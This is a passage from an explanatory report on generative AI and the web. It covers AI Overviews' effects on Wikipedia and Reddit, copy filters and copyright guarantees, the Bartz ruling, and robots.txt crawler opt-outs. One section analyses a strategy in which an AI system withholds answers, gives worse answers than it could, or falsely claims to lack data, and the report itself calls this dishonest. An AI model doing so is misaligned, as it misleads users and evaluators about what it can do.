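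The average English article in the German comparison received 4,222 search visits a month before May 2024 and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 15.7%. The average German article fell from 624 to 557, or 10.8%. The fall common to both languages presumably has a cause other than AI Overviews in the US, such as the season. Relative to German, English visits fell by 1 − 0.843/0.892, or 5.45%. Relative to French, they fell by 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month.

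The comparison relies on English and European readers otherwise changing their habits in the same way. The drift that Ibrahim and Zaki found on Reddit could be a problem here too. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested a false launch date in March 2024 and, reassuringly, found no significant effect. But their data from before the launch covered only five months, from winter to spring, while the later data ran from May to December. If Americans always use Wikipedia less in summer than Germans do, the estimated effect of overviews could include part of that difference.

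The estimate also depends on the comparison used. When the researchers used Japanese articles and a shorter period, they found a fall of 16.5%. They treat this only as supporting evidence, partly because the Japanese edition's readers differ considerably from those of the German and French editions. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that Google disputes the measure of search visits itself. A loss of around 5% is the best estimate for Wikipedia, but it is considerably less certain than the click results from the randomised experiment.

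Wikipedia does not sell advertisements, so when it loses a visit, it may lose an editor or donor. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a site that does sell them would lose between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month from the same number of lost visits. The range is wide because advertising rates vary, and the estimate does not include lost subscriptions.

### More comments on Reddit

Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found the opposite on Reddit. They used a rule that keeps adult communities out of AI Overviews, although Google still lists them in its ordinary results. They compared 70,683 general communities with 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025, and took 15 August 2024, when Google launched overviews in six more countries, as the starting date.

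Daily comments in the average general community rose from 105.4 before that date to 114.5 after it. In adult communities they fell from 32.3 to 28.8. General communities therefore gained 12.6 comments a day relative to adult communities, or 12.0% of the general communities' earlier level. The number of people commenting each day rose by 12.4%. The researchers found no clear change in the number of new posts or of people writing them.

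Comments are closer to new work than clicks are. On an advice forum, the post is usually the question and the comments contain the answers, so more comments may mean people contribute more of what AI systems later retrieve. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the extra comments were useful or whether people wrote them without AI.

About a quarter of the estimated gain comes from the decline in adult communities. If they declined for reasons unrelated to Google, the method wrongly counts that decline as a benefit of overviews for the other communities. Ibrahim and Zaki found that different kinds of Reddit community can drift apart by more than 10% in an ordinary year, which is almost as large as the whole effect here. Zhang and colleagues tested three earlier dates, including the announcement of Reddit's licensing deal with Google, and found no sign of a false gain. But those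 tests covered only 30 days on each side, so they could miss a slow drift. Zhang and colleagues also calculated that the result for comments would lose statistical significance if the two groups later drifted apart by more than 30% of the largest difference seen before the launch.

The researchers used an AI model to separate communities where people mainly look up facts from those where they want opinions, advice and other people's experiences. Overviews added about 7.7 comments a day in the factual communities and 17.6 in the experience-based ones. One explanation is that a summary can fully answer a question about the capital of France, but someone wondering what it is like to live in Paris may want to read the whole discussion and join in.

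This benefit shrank after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025. The estimated gain fell from about 17 comments a day to fewer than 5 in experience-based communities, and from about 8 to 5 in factual ones. AI Mode answers follow-up questions, which may satisfy some of the curiosity that used to send people to Reddit. The post-launch estimates rest on only about four months of data.

### Why the estimates differ, and which sources gain

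The fall of about 40% in the experiment is compatible with the fall of about 5% on Wikipedia because the experiment's figure covers only searches that showed an overview. The Wikipedia figure covers all search visits to English Wikipedia, including those from countries that did not yet have overviews and from searches that never triggered one.

A rough calculation shows how a large effect on some visits can produce a small average effect across all of them. Suppose 40% of visits came from the United States, an overview appeared for 18% of the relevant searches, as in Pew's data, and each overview cut clicks by 40%. Total search visits would fall by 0.40 × 0.18 × 0.40, or 2.9%. If overviews appeared on 41% of searches, as in the experiment, the fall would be 6.6%. The Wikipedia estimates lie between the two. The calculation leaves out the countries that received overviews in August 2024, so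 the effect of each overview on Wikipedia could be smaller than 40%.

The difference between Wikipedia and Reddit probably has more to do with what each site offers. Wikipedia contains facts that fit in a short summary and usually appears near the top of the ordinary results, where overviews reduce clicks the most. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan observe that Reddit often ranks lower in the ordinary results but is among the sources that overviews cite most. Reddit therefore had fewer clicks to lose and could gain more attention from citations. Its small and medium-sized communities gained the most in percentage terms, which is consistent with citations leading people to communities they would not have found otherwise.

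The studies also measured different things. A person who stops visiting Wikipedia counts as a loss immediately, even if she would never have edited it, while a regular Reddit user who writes more comments counts as a gain even if Google sends the site fewer visitors. None of the studies measured both visits and new work at the same source.

Broader traffic figures are discouraging for publishers whose work readers mainly use as information. Chartbeat, which measures website audiences, found that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Neowin. Chatbots supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views, so they did not replace the loss. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025 and that the company cut 21% of its staff.

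The Business Insider case shows how losing visits can lead to less new reporting, by leaving fewer journalists to do it. AI Overviews cannot account for all of the decline in visits, which began two years before their US launch. The 34% fall in Chartbeat's data also includes the effects of every other change in how people look for news.

### Google's reply

Google disagrees with the publishers. Reid, who heads Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that total clicks to websites from unpaid results were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. She also argued that people now arrive with more interest in the page. Google counts a click as high quality if the person does not quickly return to the results. Reid has since said that overviews remove "bounce clicks" rather than useful visits, according to Search Engine Journal.

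Agarwal and Sen tested the argument about quality by measuring how often people used the back button, how often they left a page within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of these measures differed between people who saw overviews and people who did not. If overviews mostly removed careless clicks, the remaining visits should have been longer and more engaged. Sen acknowledged in the interview with Seufert that Google might be measuring something the experiment could not observe, such as later purchases.

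Google's point about volume could be true without contradicting the experiment. If overviews cut clicks per search by 19% but people searched about 23% more than the year before, total clicks would stay the same. People might search more because of new habits, new devices or a growing population. The experiment found no increase in searching from overviews over two weeks, so publishers would still get fewer clicks than they would without overviews. A stable total could also hide large losses at some sites and gains at others.

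Outsiders cannot settle this because Google has not published the figures. Its new report for website owners shows how their pages appear in AI features but not how many clicks they get, according to Search Engine Journal. One site estimated the number by opting out of the AI features, a choice covered in a later section. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports the result, along with a possible rise in clicks on the site's ordinary listings. One site cannot represent the web, but the figure shows that some sources may get many more visits from citations than the average.

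### Designs that might send more people to the sources

Moving the overview down the page looks like the most promising change. In the experiment, overviews below the top position had almost no effect on clicks. But Google decided where each one appeared, and it may put them lower when it expects people to want a particular website. If so, moving the other overviews down might recover only some of the lost clicks. Researchers could test this by placing overviews at random positions, which Agarwal and Sen did not do.

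The effect of shorter summaries is harder to assess. Agarwal suggested in the interview that Google could show only a line or two. Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk followed 70 people through eight search tasks and found that 88% clicked "show more" to expand a shortened overview, according to PPC Land, so a button would not stop many people from reading the rest. The typical user scrolled through only about 30% of the text, which suggests that many got what they needed from the beginning. Pew's typical summary was 67 words long. Cutting it to 20 would not send people to the source if those 20 words still contained the answer.

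Google could also show an overview only when someone asks for one. The survey results suggest users would lose little, since people whose overviews disappeared were as satisfied as everyone else. People with a question that needs several sources could request a summary, and those who just wanted a website would see the links first. Nobody has yet tested how many people would ask for the summary, or whether asking would soon become a habit.

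Making links more visible would leave the overview in place. Google has been adding links to its AI results, including a scrolling row of them, but Agarwal said the effect is not yet known. By the earlier calculation, doubling clicks on citations would help the cited sites but return only about 52 of the 276 clicks per 1,000 searches that the ordinary results lost.

Putting the overviews lower on the page might cost Google little advertising income. Agarwal and Sen found no measurable change in clicks on advertisements when they hid the overviews, although their experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. But Google may still have little reason to send more people to other websites, because it competes with chatbots that answer questions directly. Seufert thinks this competition led Google to introduce the overviews, and Agarwal doubts that the company will make them less prominent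 unless regulators require it.

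## Limiting what a model outputs: copy filters and withheld answers

A developer can hold back some of what a model would otherwise show, as well as moving an AI summary down the page. A copy filter blocks text, code or images that are too similar to protected work. A system can also decline to answer some questions, so that people ask and answer them in public.

### GitHub Copilot's filter

GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Its owner, GitHub, also hosts a huge number of public code projects. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes a setting, introduced that June, that lets programmers block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code.

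Copilot compares each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. If the customer chooses Block, Copilot discards a match or near match before the programmer sees it. If the customer chooses Allow, Copilot shows the code and lists the matching files and any licences it found. GitHub says fewer than 1% of suggestions typically match.

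The index leaves out private repositories and code on other websites. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so recent code may be missing. GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (February 2026) that the coding agent, a version of Copilot that carries out whole tasks, does not support Block. Even if the customer has chosen Block, the agent shows the matching code and highlights it in a log.

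GitHub Copilot's Block setting prevents a copy, but the programmer never learns whose code the suggestion matched. The Allow setting links to the matching code, which gives its author a chance of credit, as a citation does. Neither setting identifies who wrote the code first. GitHub suggests testing the feature with FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that many people have solved in nearly the same way. GitHub's sample log lists two matching repositories, but their authors may have written the code independently, and the model may not have learned the solution from either.

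Text matching can also miss copying. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) ran the code that models generated to check whether it behaved like functions in the training data. Some of it did, even though its text looked different from the training code. Conversely, a filter set to catch very short matches would block phrases that people and models write independently every day.

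### Near access-freeness

An index can protect only the works in it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed a guarantee that does not depend on comparing texts, in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). They compare a model with a "safe" model that never had access to the protected work. A model is *k*-near access-free if, for every protected work *C*, every prompt *x* and every output *y*,

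*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(*y* | *x*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives the output, and safe_C is the probability that a model trained without *C* gives it. If *k* is 2, the model can be at most four times as likely to give any given output as the model trained without *C*. A model trained without a particular poem has almost no chance of producing it, so a model at most four times as likely to do so also has almost no chance.

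Training a separate safe model for every protected work would cost far too much. Vyas and colleagues need only two models:

1. Divide the training data in half, so that each protected work is in only one half.
2. Train one model, *q*₁, on the first half and another, *q*₂, on the second. For any protected work, at least one of the two has never seen it.
3. Give each possible output the smaller of its two probabilities.
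4. Divide all of these by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.

The bound depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each output. TV is 0 if the models behave identically and 1 if they never produce the same output. If we take the smaller of the two probabilities for each output, these add up to 1 − TV, so dividing by that total makes an output at most 1/(1 − TV) times as likely as it was under either model. Therefore *k* is at most −log₂(1 − TV).

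Suppose someone asks each model for a poem. Each has memorised a protected poem from its own half and recites it 75% of the time:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller probability | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected poem A | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protected poem B | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| New poem X | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| New poem Y | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The distance is (0.75 + 0.75)/2 = 0.75, so *k* is −log₂(0.25) = 2. The new poems become exactly four times as likely, and the combined model never writes the protected ones. If model 2 had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing poem A by accident, the combined model's chance would be at most four in a billion.

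Each model learns from only half the data, which could make it worse. Vyas and colleagues therefore also offer a method that keeps a model trained on all the data. The method draws an answer, rejects it if the full model assigns it a much higher probability than at least one of the safe models does, and then draws another. If the developer allows a larger gap, the method rejects fewer answers but gives weaker protection.

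### Where the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that no protected work has copies in both halves. But a famous poem may appear on thousands of websites, in anthologies and in essays that quote it. Vyas and colleagues suggest removing duplicates or grouping related works, and they extend the method to works that appear several times. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) cites several researchers who think removing duplicates this thoroughly is infeasible for large models.

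Cohen also proves that near access-free models can still allow word-for-word copying. The guarantee limits what one answer can reveal, so small amounts can add up over many prompts. It can also fail on a single prompt if the prompt contains the work's ideas, even without any of its wording. Cohen nevertheless thinks the method may protect people in many ordinary situations.

Another objection is legal. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, point out that someone who copies a work cannot defend himself by showing that he would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen proposes a different guarantee, which protects users who would have been unlikely to copy if the model had never had access to the work. It would not protect a user who pastes in a poem and asks for it back.

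In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) developed a more practical version. They pair a large model with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. As the large model writes, the method pulls its word choices towards the small model's, with a limit on how far they may differ. In tests with 16 copyrighted novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the large and small models. With one pair of models, it took only about 1.1 times as long to run.

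The mathematical guarantee is weaker than that result suggests, because the budget grows with every token. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, calculates that at He and colleagues' setting, a 200-token answer has a budget of 600 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A budget of about 160 nats is enough to let a model reproduce a typical protected passage of 50 tokens with certainty. The guarantee did not rule out copying any of the 758 passages in the test.

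This does not contradict the fall in measured copying, since a method can reduce copying by more than anyone can prove. But when Vijayavallabh made the budget small enough to give any guarantee for a 50-token passage, AI judges found no difference in quality between the answers and those of the small model alone.

Vijayavallabh's alternative is to write several drafts with the safe model and choose the best. With 64 drafts, no output can be more than 64 times as likely as it would be in a single draft, however long it is. But the answer can't be better than the best draft, and the largest openly licensed model that passed Vijayavallabh's checks had about 7 billion weights and was far less capable than the leading models.

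### How much copying remains

Estimates of copying depend heavily on how long a match has to be. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) counted matches of at least 50 characters and found that 7% to 15% of the text models wrote in response to ordinary requests also appeared on the internet. Fifty characters is about eight or nine words, so some of these matches will be stock phrases.

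Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often short matches come from predictable wording rather than memorisation. They compared Wikipedia passages in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with passages from articles written after its training data ended. The model completed 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages it had seen, and for about 1.84% of those it could not have seen. So about a quarter of the apparent memorisation at 10 tokens was probably predictable wording. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

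Average rates can hide heavy memorisation of particular works. Cooper and colleagues compared books that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had trained on with newer books by the same authors. They found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

Much of this memorised text would almost never appear in an answer. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues estimate that the model could reproduce 12.3% word for word in a realistic number of attempts. The 12.3% matters more to an author worried about lost sales, while the 68.5% may matter more in a dispute over whether the weights contain a copy of the book.

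Other models reproduce little of their training data. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, the model reproduced about 0.5% of functions nearly word for word because it had trained on them. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) tested a model trained on a large collection of Portuguese web pages. In over 99% of samples, the model's output matched no more than six consecutive words of the training text.

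Developers can also reduce copying during training. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of language models trained with a "Goldfish" loss, which leaves some tokens out of each passage when adjusting the weights. The models still learn from the surrounding text but are less likely to learn to reproduce the whole passage. Their word-for-word recall stayed at the level expected without memorisation, even for passages that appeared many times in the training data. This protection still applies when people run the models on their own computers, where they could switch off a separate filter.

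### What a perfect filter leaves untouched

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. In Cohen's example, a cookbook's text and photographs may be under copyright, but the method for cooking a dish is not. Vyas and colleagues designed their guarantee around this distinction, so it lets a model use facts and ideas from protected works. They also treat an artist's style as free to use, as long as the output does not resemble a particular picture too closely.

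A reader can therefore get most of what she wanted from a newspaper article in different words. If a local paper reports that the Millbrook pool will close on Sundays, a chatbot can pass on the news without copying a sentence. Google's AI Overviews can reduce visits to websites in the same way. Blocking Copilot suggestions that match public code would likewise make little difference to how many programmers need to ask for help, because fewer than 1% of its suggestions match.

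A copy filter could recover some of the regional photographer's lost earnings. Each set of pictures costs her 80 to make, and AI has cut her earnings per set from 100 to 60. Suppose she lost 5 of that 40 to near-copies of her own pictures and 35 to new pictures of the same kind. A perfect filter would recover the 5, raising her earnings to 65 per set. She would still stop working because that is less than her costs, but a colleague with the same earnings whose sets cost 62 would now continue.

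Copy filters matter more when people want the exact work. A reader who can get a whole novel from a chatbot has little reason to buy it, and a summary is a poor replacement for most novels. The same is true of poems and song lyrics. People mainly want information from reference works, news and programming advice, so a filter protects much less of the maker's return.

### Filters in the Bartz ruling

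Filters can also affect whether AI companies have to pay for training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), three authors sued Anthropic in federal district court in Northern California for copying their books. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

Alsup accepted for the purposes of the ruling that Anthropic's models had memorised the books almost word for word. But Anthropic used software to filter what users typed and what they saw, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy. Alsup compared the software to the limits on how much of a book Google Books shows its users. If infringing text had reached users, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case".

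US judges weigh four factors when deciding whether copying is fair use. The absence of infringing outputs helped Anthropic on three of them: the purpose of the use, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the books. The remaining factor, the nature of the copied works, favoured the authors.

The authors also argued that AI would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup assumed that it would, but said copyright law does not protect authors from this kind of competition. He compared their complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. He also rejected their claim that they had lost income from training licences, because the law does not entitle them to that market. He ruled that training on the books was legal but keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later settled the piracy claims.

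Under this reasoning, a filter can make a developer less likely to have to pay. It removes the authors' strongest complaint but still allows competing books, which the judge considered irrelevant. An author might then lose sales to new AI-written thrillers and have no claim to compensation, because the filter kept the model from reproducing hers.

Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025) advised AI developers to filter and monitor outputs because the absence of infringing text was central to the ruling. Contractual protection can also depend on filters. According to Microsoft's *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*, GitHub will take legal responsibility for Copilot's suggestions to business customers only if they block matches to public code. GitHub has announced an extension of that protection to customers who use its code references.

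Bartz may have limited influence because it is one judge's decision in a case whose record contained no infringing outputs. Wiggin and Dana's *Bartz v. Anthropic* points out that the judge did not decide whether the text a model produces before filtering is an illegal copy. Two days after the Bartz ruling, another judge in the same court found that Meta's training was fair use, but described his own ruling as limited.

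According to *Copyright Office Issues Key Guidance on Fair Use in Generative AI Training*, the US Copyright Office agrees that preventing infringing outputs makes it easier to justify copying whole works. But it also wants courts to consider effects on the wider market, not just on sales of the copied work. If courts do this, a filter will be a weaker defence against authors who can show that AI-written books have replaced theirs.

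A filter could even give authors something to sell, because an AI company that wants to display full song lyrics or newspaper articles would need permission to let them through. The company could still use the facts in an article without permission, so the source would have little to sell if readers were content with a paraphrase.

### Declining to answer so that people will

Copy filters let a model answer as long as it uses different words. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*, ask what would happen if a model sometimes gave no useful answer. They suggest that a model could stay silent about a new subject, such as a recently released programming library, until people had discussed it on a public forum, and then learn from the discussion.

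Their mathematical model makes these assumptions:

- There is one AI system and one forum, and the AI system starts with no data on the subject.
- In each round, people choose between the two according to how useful they expect each to be, although some choose the worse one.
- The forum is equally useful in every round.
- The company chooses what share of its users to answer, and everyone it turns away asks the forum instead.
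- Every question on the forum adds to the data, which the company can use in the next round without paying.

Taitler and Ben-Porat give an example with ten rounds. An answer from the forum is always worth 0.5 to a user. The AI system's answers start at 0 and improve as data accumulate, following the formula 1 − *e*^(−0.3*D*), where *D* is the amount of data and 1 is a full round of forum questions. They compare a system that always answers with one that stays silent for the first four rounds. Working through their formulas gives the following timeline:

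| Round | Always answers: value of an answer | Always answers: share of questions | Silent at first: value of an answer | Silent at first: share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | – | 0% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 8% | – | 0% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 35% | – | 0% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 59% | – | 0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 71% | 0.70 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 88% | 0.74 | 92% |

Over the ten rounds, the company that waits earns about 5% more, and users are about 8% better off, partly because they avoid bad answers. In round 3, for example, 35% of people would have used an AI system that was worse than the forum.

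The forum receives about 12% more questions in total if the AI system waits. After round 4, however, it receives only about half as many as it would have if the system had always answered, because the better-informed system draws more people away once it starts answering. Waiting produces more public knowledge about each new subject, but a forum would need a steady supply of new subjects to stay busy.

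Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. Answering fewer questions in any one round leaves the system with more data in every later round, and at least as many users. But the company can earn more while users end up worse off, or users can gain while the company earns less.

The company gains partly because the example assumes that revenue rises with the square of the share of questions answered, so doubling the share quadruples revenue. If revenue rose in proportion to that share, withholding answers in the same four rounds would cut the company's revenue by about 15%.

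Withholding answers is most likely to help when the AI system still performs poorly. In the example, it makes users better off in the same round if the system's answers are worth less than about 0.37, compared with 0.5 for the forum's. Taitler and Ben-Porat show that a regulator could require the company to withhold answers in such a round without harming users overall, if the company also promised to keep withholding them until their value passed that level. The regulator would need to measure the quality of answers on a subject about which little information is assumed to exist.

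### A forum that loses its users

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024), examines whether people are better off having an AI system at all. In Braess's paradox, adding a road can make everyone's journey longer because each driver chooses the route that looks fastest. An AI system can similarly leave people worse off if it draws them away from a forum that is useful only because many people use it.

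Suppose a busy forum is worth 0.8 to each user in every round, and a new AI system is worth 0.9, so everyone switches. By the next round, the world has changed and the system's answers are worth only 0.4, but nobody goes back because an empty forum is worth nothing. Each person made a sensible choice, but over the two rounds they get 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, compared with 1.6 if the AI system had never existed.

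This is a problem for withholding answers, which relies on the forum being equally useful however many people use it. If most experts have already left, questions from the users a model turns away may go unanswered. The strategy would therefore be more likely to work if companies adopted it while a forum was still active.

### Rivals and honesty

The most serious difficulty is competition. Taitler and Ben-Porat assume there is only one AI system, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If ChatGPT declined to answer a programmer's question about a new library, the programmer could ask Claude or Gemini instead of posting it on Stack Overflow.

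Suppose two AI companies each earn 10 if both answer every question. If both withhold some answers, each earns 12, because more public discussion improves their later models. If only one withholds answers, it earns 6 and its rival earns 14. Each company earns more by answering everything, whatever the other does, so both do and each earns 10. Taitler and Ben-Porat call this a tragedy of the commons. A rule that applied to every company could prevent it, but people could still get answers from models they run themselves.

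An exclusive deal with a forum would only partly help a company that withholds answers. It would stop rivals from training on the discussions prompted by the withheld answers, but they could still take the company's users in the meantime.

Withholding answers can also be dishonest. Taitler and Ben-Porat's definition of selective response includes giving a worse answer than the system could, or falsely claiming not to have enough data. Either would make it harder for users and evaluators to know what the system can do. Saying "I don't have reliable information about this" is honest when it is true, as it often will be in the first weeks of a new subject. As the system improves, that will stop being true, and the company would have to either answer or mislead people about why it won't.

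### What happens when an answer is missing

Taitler and Ben-Porat's work is theoretical, but some evidence comes from cases where people could not get an AI answer for other reasons. People visited more websites when Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews. Activity also held up better on Russian and Chinese programming forums, where few people could use ChatGPT, than on Stack Overflow. Both results suggest that some people turn to human sources when AI does not answer.

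The evidence from Reddit supports the opposite conclusion. If AI Overviews caused the rise in comments that Zhang and colleagues measured there, withholding them would have reduced contributions to Reddit. Withholding an answer seems more promising when the answer would replace a discussion than when it would introduce people to one.

In a milder version, a company's system could give its best answer, say which part is uncertain, and, if the user agrees, post the question on a public forum. The user would have less reason to leave for a rival, and the next person with the same problem could find the discussion. But people would still have to reply, and a forum that has shrunk as much as Stack Overflow may no longer have enough of them.

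## Blocking crawlers and opting out

Only the company that runs a model can filter its output or withhold an answer. A website's owner has the blunter option of keeping the company's crawlers off the site.

### How a site owner refuses

The usual method is a plain text file called robots.txt, part of a protocol that dates from 1994. Crawlers are supposed to read the file before they fetch anything else on the site. Each rule names a crawler and the pages it should avoid. This one asks OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from the whole site:

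```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The rule applies to only one crawler, so OpenAI's search crawler can still visit. Some names in these files don't belong to any crawler. For example, a site can use a rule against "Google-Extended" to ask Google not to train its Gemini models on the pages that Googlebot collects. The rule doesn't stop Googlebot's visits, because Googlebot collects pages for several purposes.

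People often can't edit the robots.txt file on the sites that host their work. The regional photographer has no control over her agency's file, or over a blog that reposted her pictures. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of stating preferences about crawling and AI. The three in the original robots exclusion protocol have no setting specific to AI. Several newer ones separate training from other uses, and one of them, TDMRep, can store the refusal in a picture's metadata, where it might survive copying.

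All of these are requests. To enforce a refusal, a site needs a way to recognise the crawler and withhold the page. Cloudflare can do this for the more than 20% of web domains whose traffic it handles. But a crawler can pretend to be an ordinary browser. Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of verified bots in 2025 after documenting crawlers that did this.

### Crawlers that serve search and training at once

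Blocking crawlers by name works badly when one crawler collects pages for two purposes. If a site blocks Googlebot to keep its articles out of Gemini, it also disappears from Google's search results.

In July 2026 Cloudflare tried to force companies to separate their crawlers. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker sort crawlers into those that build a search index, those that train models, and agents that act for a person in real time. From 15 September, a crawler with several purposes would have to satisfy the strictest rule for any of them. Customers who had blocked training would therefore block Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's BingBot, unless they changed their settings.

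Cloudflare retreated before the date arrived. In August, Lee, in *Say it once*, announced that a crawler used for both search and training could keep its access to sites that refused training if its operator met four conditions:

1. It respects a "no training" preference in robots.txt.
2. It lets site owners opt out of AI summaries.
3. It shows owners which pages were available for training, and how their pages performed in search.
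4. It shows publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's ordinary search results.

The third condition required something new, because no major operator at the time reported page by page what it had taken for training, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*.

In September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) described a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, in which a block on training now becomes a robots.txt rule and search crawlers can keep visiting. Google and Apple already honoured such rules, as Southern (2026) notes in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, and Microsoft plans to do so for Bing from early 2027. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and under 1% block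 search. Very few owners would therefore have wanted to block both.

At the end of October, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single robots.txt rule for refusing AI training. At Google, the rule will also cover Gemini's use of pages for grounding (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Microsoft will stop treating two older signals, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so owners who rely on them have to switch. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* explains that the shared rule limits how companies use content but doesn't stop their crawlers from fetching it. Owners therefore have to trust the companies to honor the opt-out after copying their pages.

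### Britain's rules for AI Overviews

Opting out of AI training does little for a publisher whose readers stop at an AI summary. Such a publisher needs control over how the summaries use its content. In February 2026, Google described building such controls as a major engineering project. On 3 June, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the rule protects a photographer's website as well as a newspaper's.

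Google began testing an opt-out switch on the day of the order. The switch applies to a whole site, so a newspaper cannot yet allow AI Overviews to use its weather page but not its investigations. The main obligations were due to take legal effect on 3 December 2026. Controls for individual pages should follow on 3 March 2027 because Google told the CMA it needed nine months to build them, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*.

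The switch may not bring readers back. Suppose the Millbrook newspaper opts out and someone asks Google about the pool's winter hours. Google can still write an overview from the council's page. The newspaper still loses clicks to the overview, and it also loses any chance of being cited there. It would gain only if the overview disappeared or became noticeably worse without its reporting. One site that opted out, described in an earlier section, lost roughly a fifth of its clicks from Google.

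### Europe's legal opt-out

In the European Union, opting out can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. If the rights holder has opted out, a company needs permission. For work published online, the opt-out should be machine-readable. The exception for scientific research in Article 3 has no opt-out, so universities may mine a work for research even if its owner objects.

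The EU's AI Act builds on this arrangement by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. The robots.txt file in Cloudflare's *Managed robots.txt* therefore includes a statement that its restrictions are reservations of rights under Article 4. This allows the restrictions to support a legal claim in Europe, although they are only requests in most countries.

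The opt-out still leaves the work to the rights holder. Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI point out that nobody can find and mark every copy of a popular picture or song. They also argue that opting out reverses the usual logic of copyright, under which a user has to ask first.

### Who restricts crawlers, and who obeys

News publishers block AI crawlers far more often than retailers do. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that about 75% of 30 large newspaper publishers blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point from mid-2023. The share was below 60% among the 500 largest news sites and below 10% among the top retailers, probably because retailers want chatbots to recommend their products.

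*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites between September 2023 and May 2025. The reputable sites kept adding AI crawlers to the blocklists in their robots.txt files, and their actual blocking matched those files more closely than the misinformation sites' did. When reputable sites succeed in blocking crawlers, the news that crawlers can still collect is less reliable on average than news as a whole.

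Crawlers do not always obey opt-outs. In August 2026 TollBit, which measures AI companies' use of websites, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that robots.txt disallowed, according to PPC Land. Hutiri and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues in which crawlers obeyed less as the rules became stricter, and many bots rarely checked the file. Lee and colleagues found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large public dataset for training image models. A copyright notice is not always a refusal, so that count overstates the number of ignored opt-outs.

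Companies also disagree about which visits robots.txt covers. Anthropic has committed to following it with its training, search and user-request crawlers. In December 2025 OpenAI removed a similar commitment from its description of ChatGPT-User, reasoning that fetching a page at a user's request isn't automated crawling. The argument has some force, because browsers don't check robots.txt either. But a person who reads ChatGPT's answer may never see the page, its advertisements or its request for a donation.

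### What refusal costs

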